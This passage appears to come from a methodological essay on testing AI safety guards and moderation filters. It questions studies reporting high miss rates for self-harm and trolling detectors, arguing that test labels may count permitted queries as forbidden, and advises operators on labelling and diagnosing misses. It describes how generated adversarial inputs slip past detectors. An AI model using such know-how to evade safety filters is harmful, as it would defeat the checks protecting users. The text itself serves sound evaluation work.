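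Rashid and colleagues treat the high pass rates in the last column as evidence of serious weaknesses in the guards. That conclusion holds only if the guards should have stopped these queries, and the evidence for this is weak. Human reviewers checked whether the queries were relevant to self-harm, which is a broader question than whether a policy forbids them. The generated queries cover user groups such as researchers and healthcare professionals, who have legitimate reasons to ask about the subject. For example, a guard should pass a nurse's question about caring for a patient.

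Counting permitted queries as forbidden can greatly inflate the miss rate. The true share of permitted queries in NodeSyn is unknown, but suppose it is 400 of every 1,000 and guard B passes all of them. Guard B passes about 564 of every 1,000 queries, so it would miss about 164 of the 600 forbidden ones. Its miss rate would then be 27%, about half of what the table suggests.

The human-written queries come from a dataset for detecting suicidal thoughts in social-media posts, so many may express distress without asking for anything harmful. Operators may want to respond to such posts with support instead of a refusal, in which case the posts don't belong in a test of forbidden content.

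The chatbots' answers also suggest that many NodeSyn queries were not dangerous in themselves. An automated rater judged only between 10% and 25% of four models' responses to be harmful or risky. However, a safe answer doesn't prove that the question was permitted, and the rater was wrong in 60 of the 700 cases that people checked. The guards' pass rates and the chatbots' failure rates also measure different things, and neither replaces a label for the query itself.

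In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave language models the profiles of invented forum users and had them write difficult test comments in real discussion threads. They then tested four detectors on the comments. On average, the detectors caught 31.1% of the abusive comments, compared with 63.2% in the human-written dataset that supplied the categories of abuse. They caught 13.5% of the comments meant as trolling, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% in two human-written collections. These rates are low even though the researchers set the detectors to flag comments more readily than usual.

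The labels on the trolling comments are fairly accurate under the study's own definition of harm. Five people judged 100 comments, 50 meant to be harmful and 50 meant to be harmless, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 96. Even if all four disagreements were over comments meant to be harmful, only 8% of those 50 would be mislabeled, though the true share could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

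The definition of trolling is the larger problem. It includes misleading other participants and repeatedly changing the subject, which a moderation tool may have no category for. The version of OpenAI's tool in the test flagged only sexual content, harassment, hate and violence. Some of the low recall on trolling therefore reflects a difference between the study's policy and the detectors' policies. The abusive comments are closer to what detectors are meant to flag, but the human check covered only trolling. Catch rates on the abusive comments also varied widely between detectors, from 0.8% to 65.6%.

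An operator can reduce these problems by having at least two people label each test input according to the filter's actual policy, without seeing the filter's verdict. They should check the inputs the filter caught as well as those it missed. Rechecking only the misses can't lower recall, because any miss found to be permitted is dropped from the count. Disputed inputs are best reported separately. If 12 of the 30 misses in the earlier test are disputed, recall is 94% with them counted as forbidden and 96.3% (470 of 488) without them.

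### Reading the misses

Lee and colleagues also mapped the generated comments for each detector, colouring caught and missed comments differently. Many of the missed comments were close to known harmful content, so they were not obviously new. The researchers suggest that subtle differences in intent and context made them hard to detect. However, flattening the embeddings into two dimensions distorts distances, and the detectors were trained models, not similarity filters.

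An operator of a similarity filter can diagnose misses more precisely by listing each missed input with its score and its nearest exemplar. If the nearest exemplar has the same meaning as the input, the cause is the embedding model or the threshold. If the exemplar is about something else, the set probably lacks the input's content.

Once a missed input becomes an exemplar, it can't be used to test the filter again, so it helps to split the sample randomly in half before the test, keeping all prompts from one family in the same half. The operator can then read the misses in one half, improve the filter, and use the untouched half to check whether coverage has improved.
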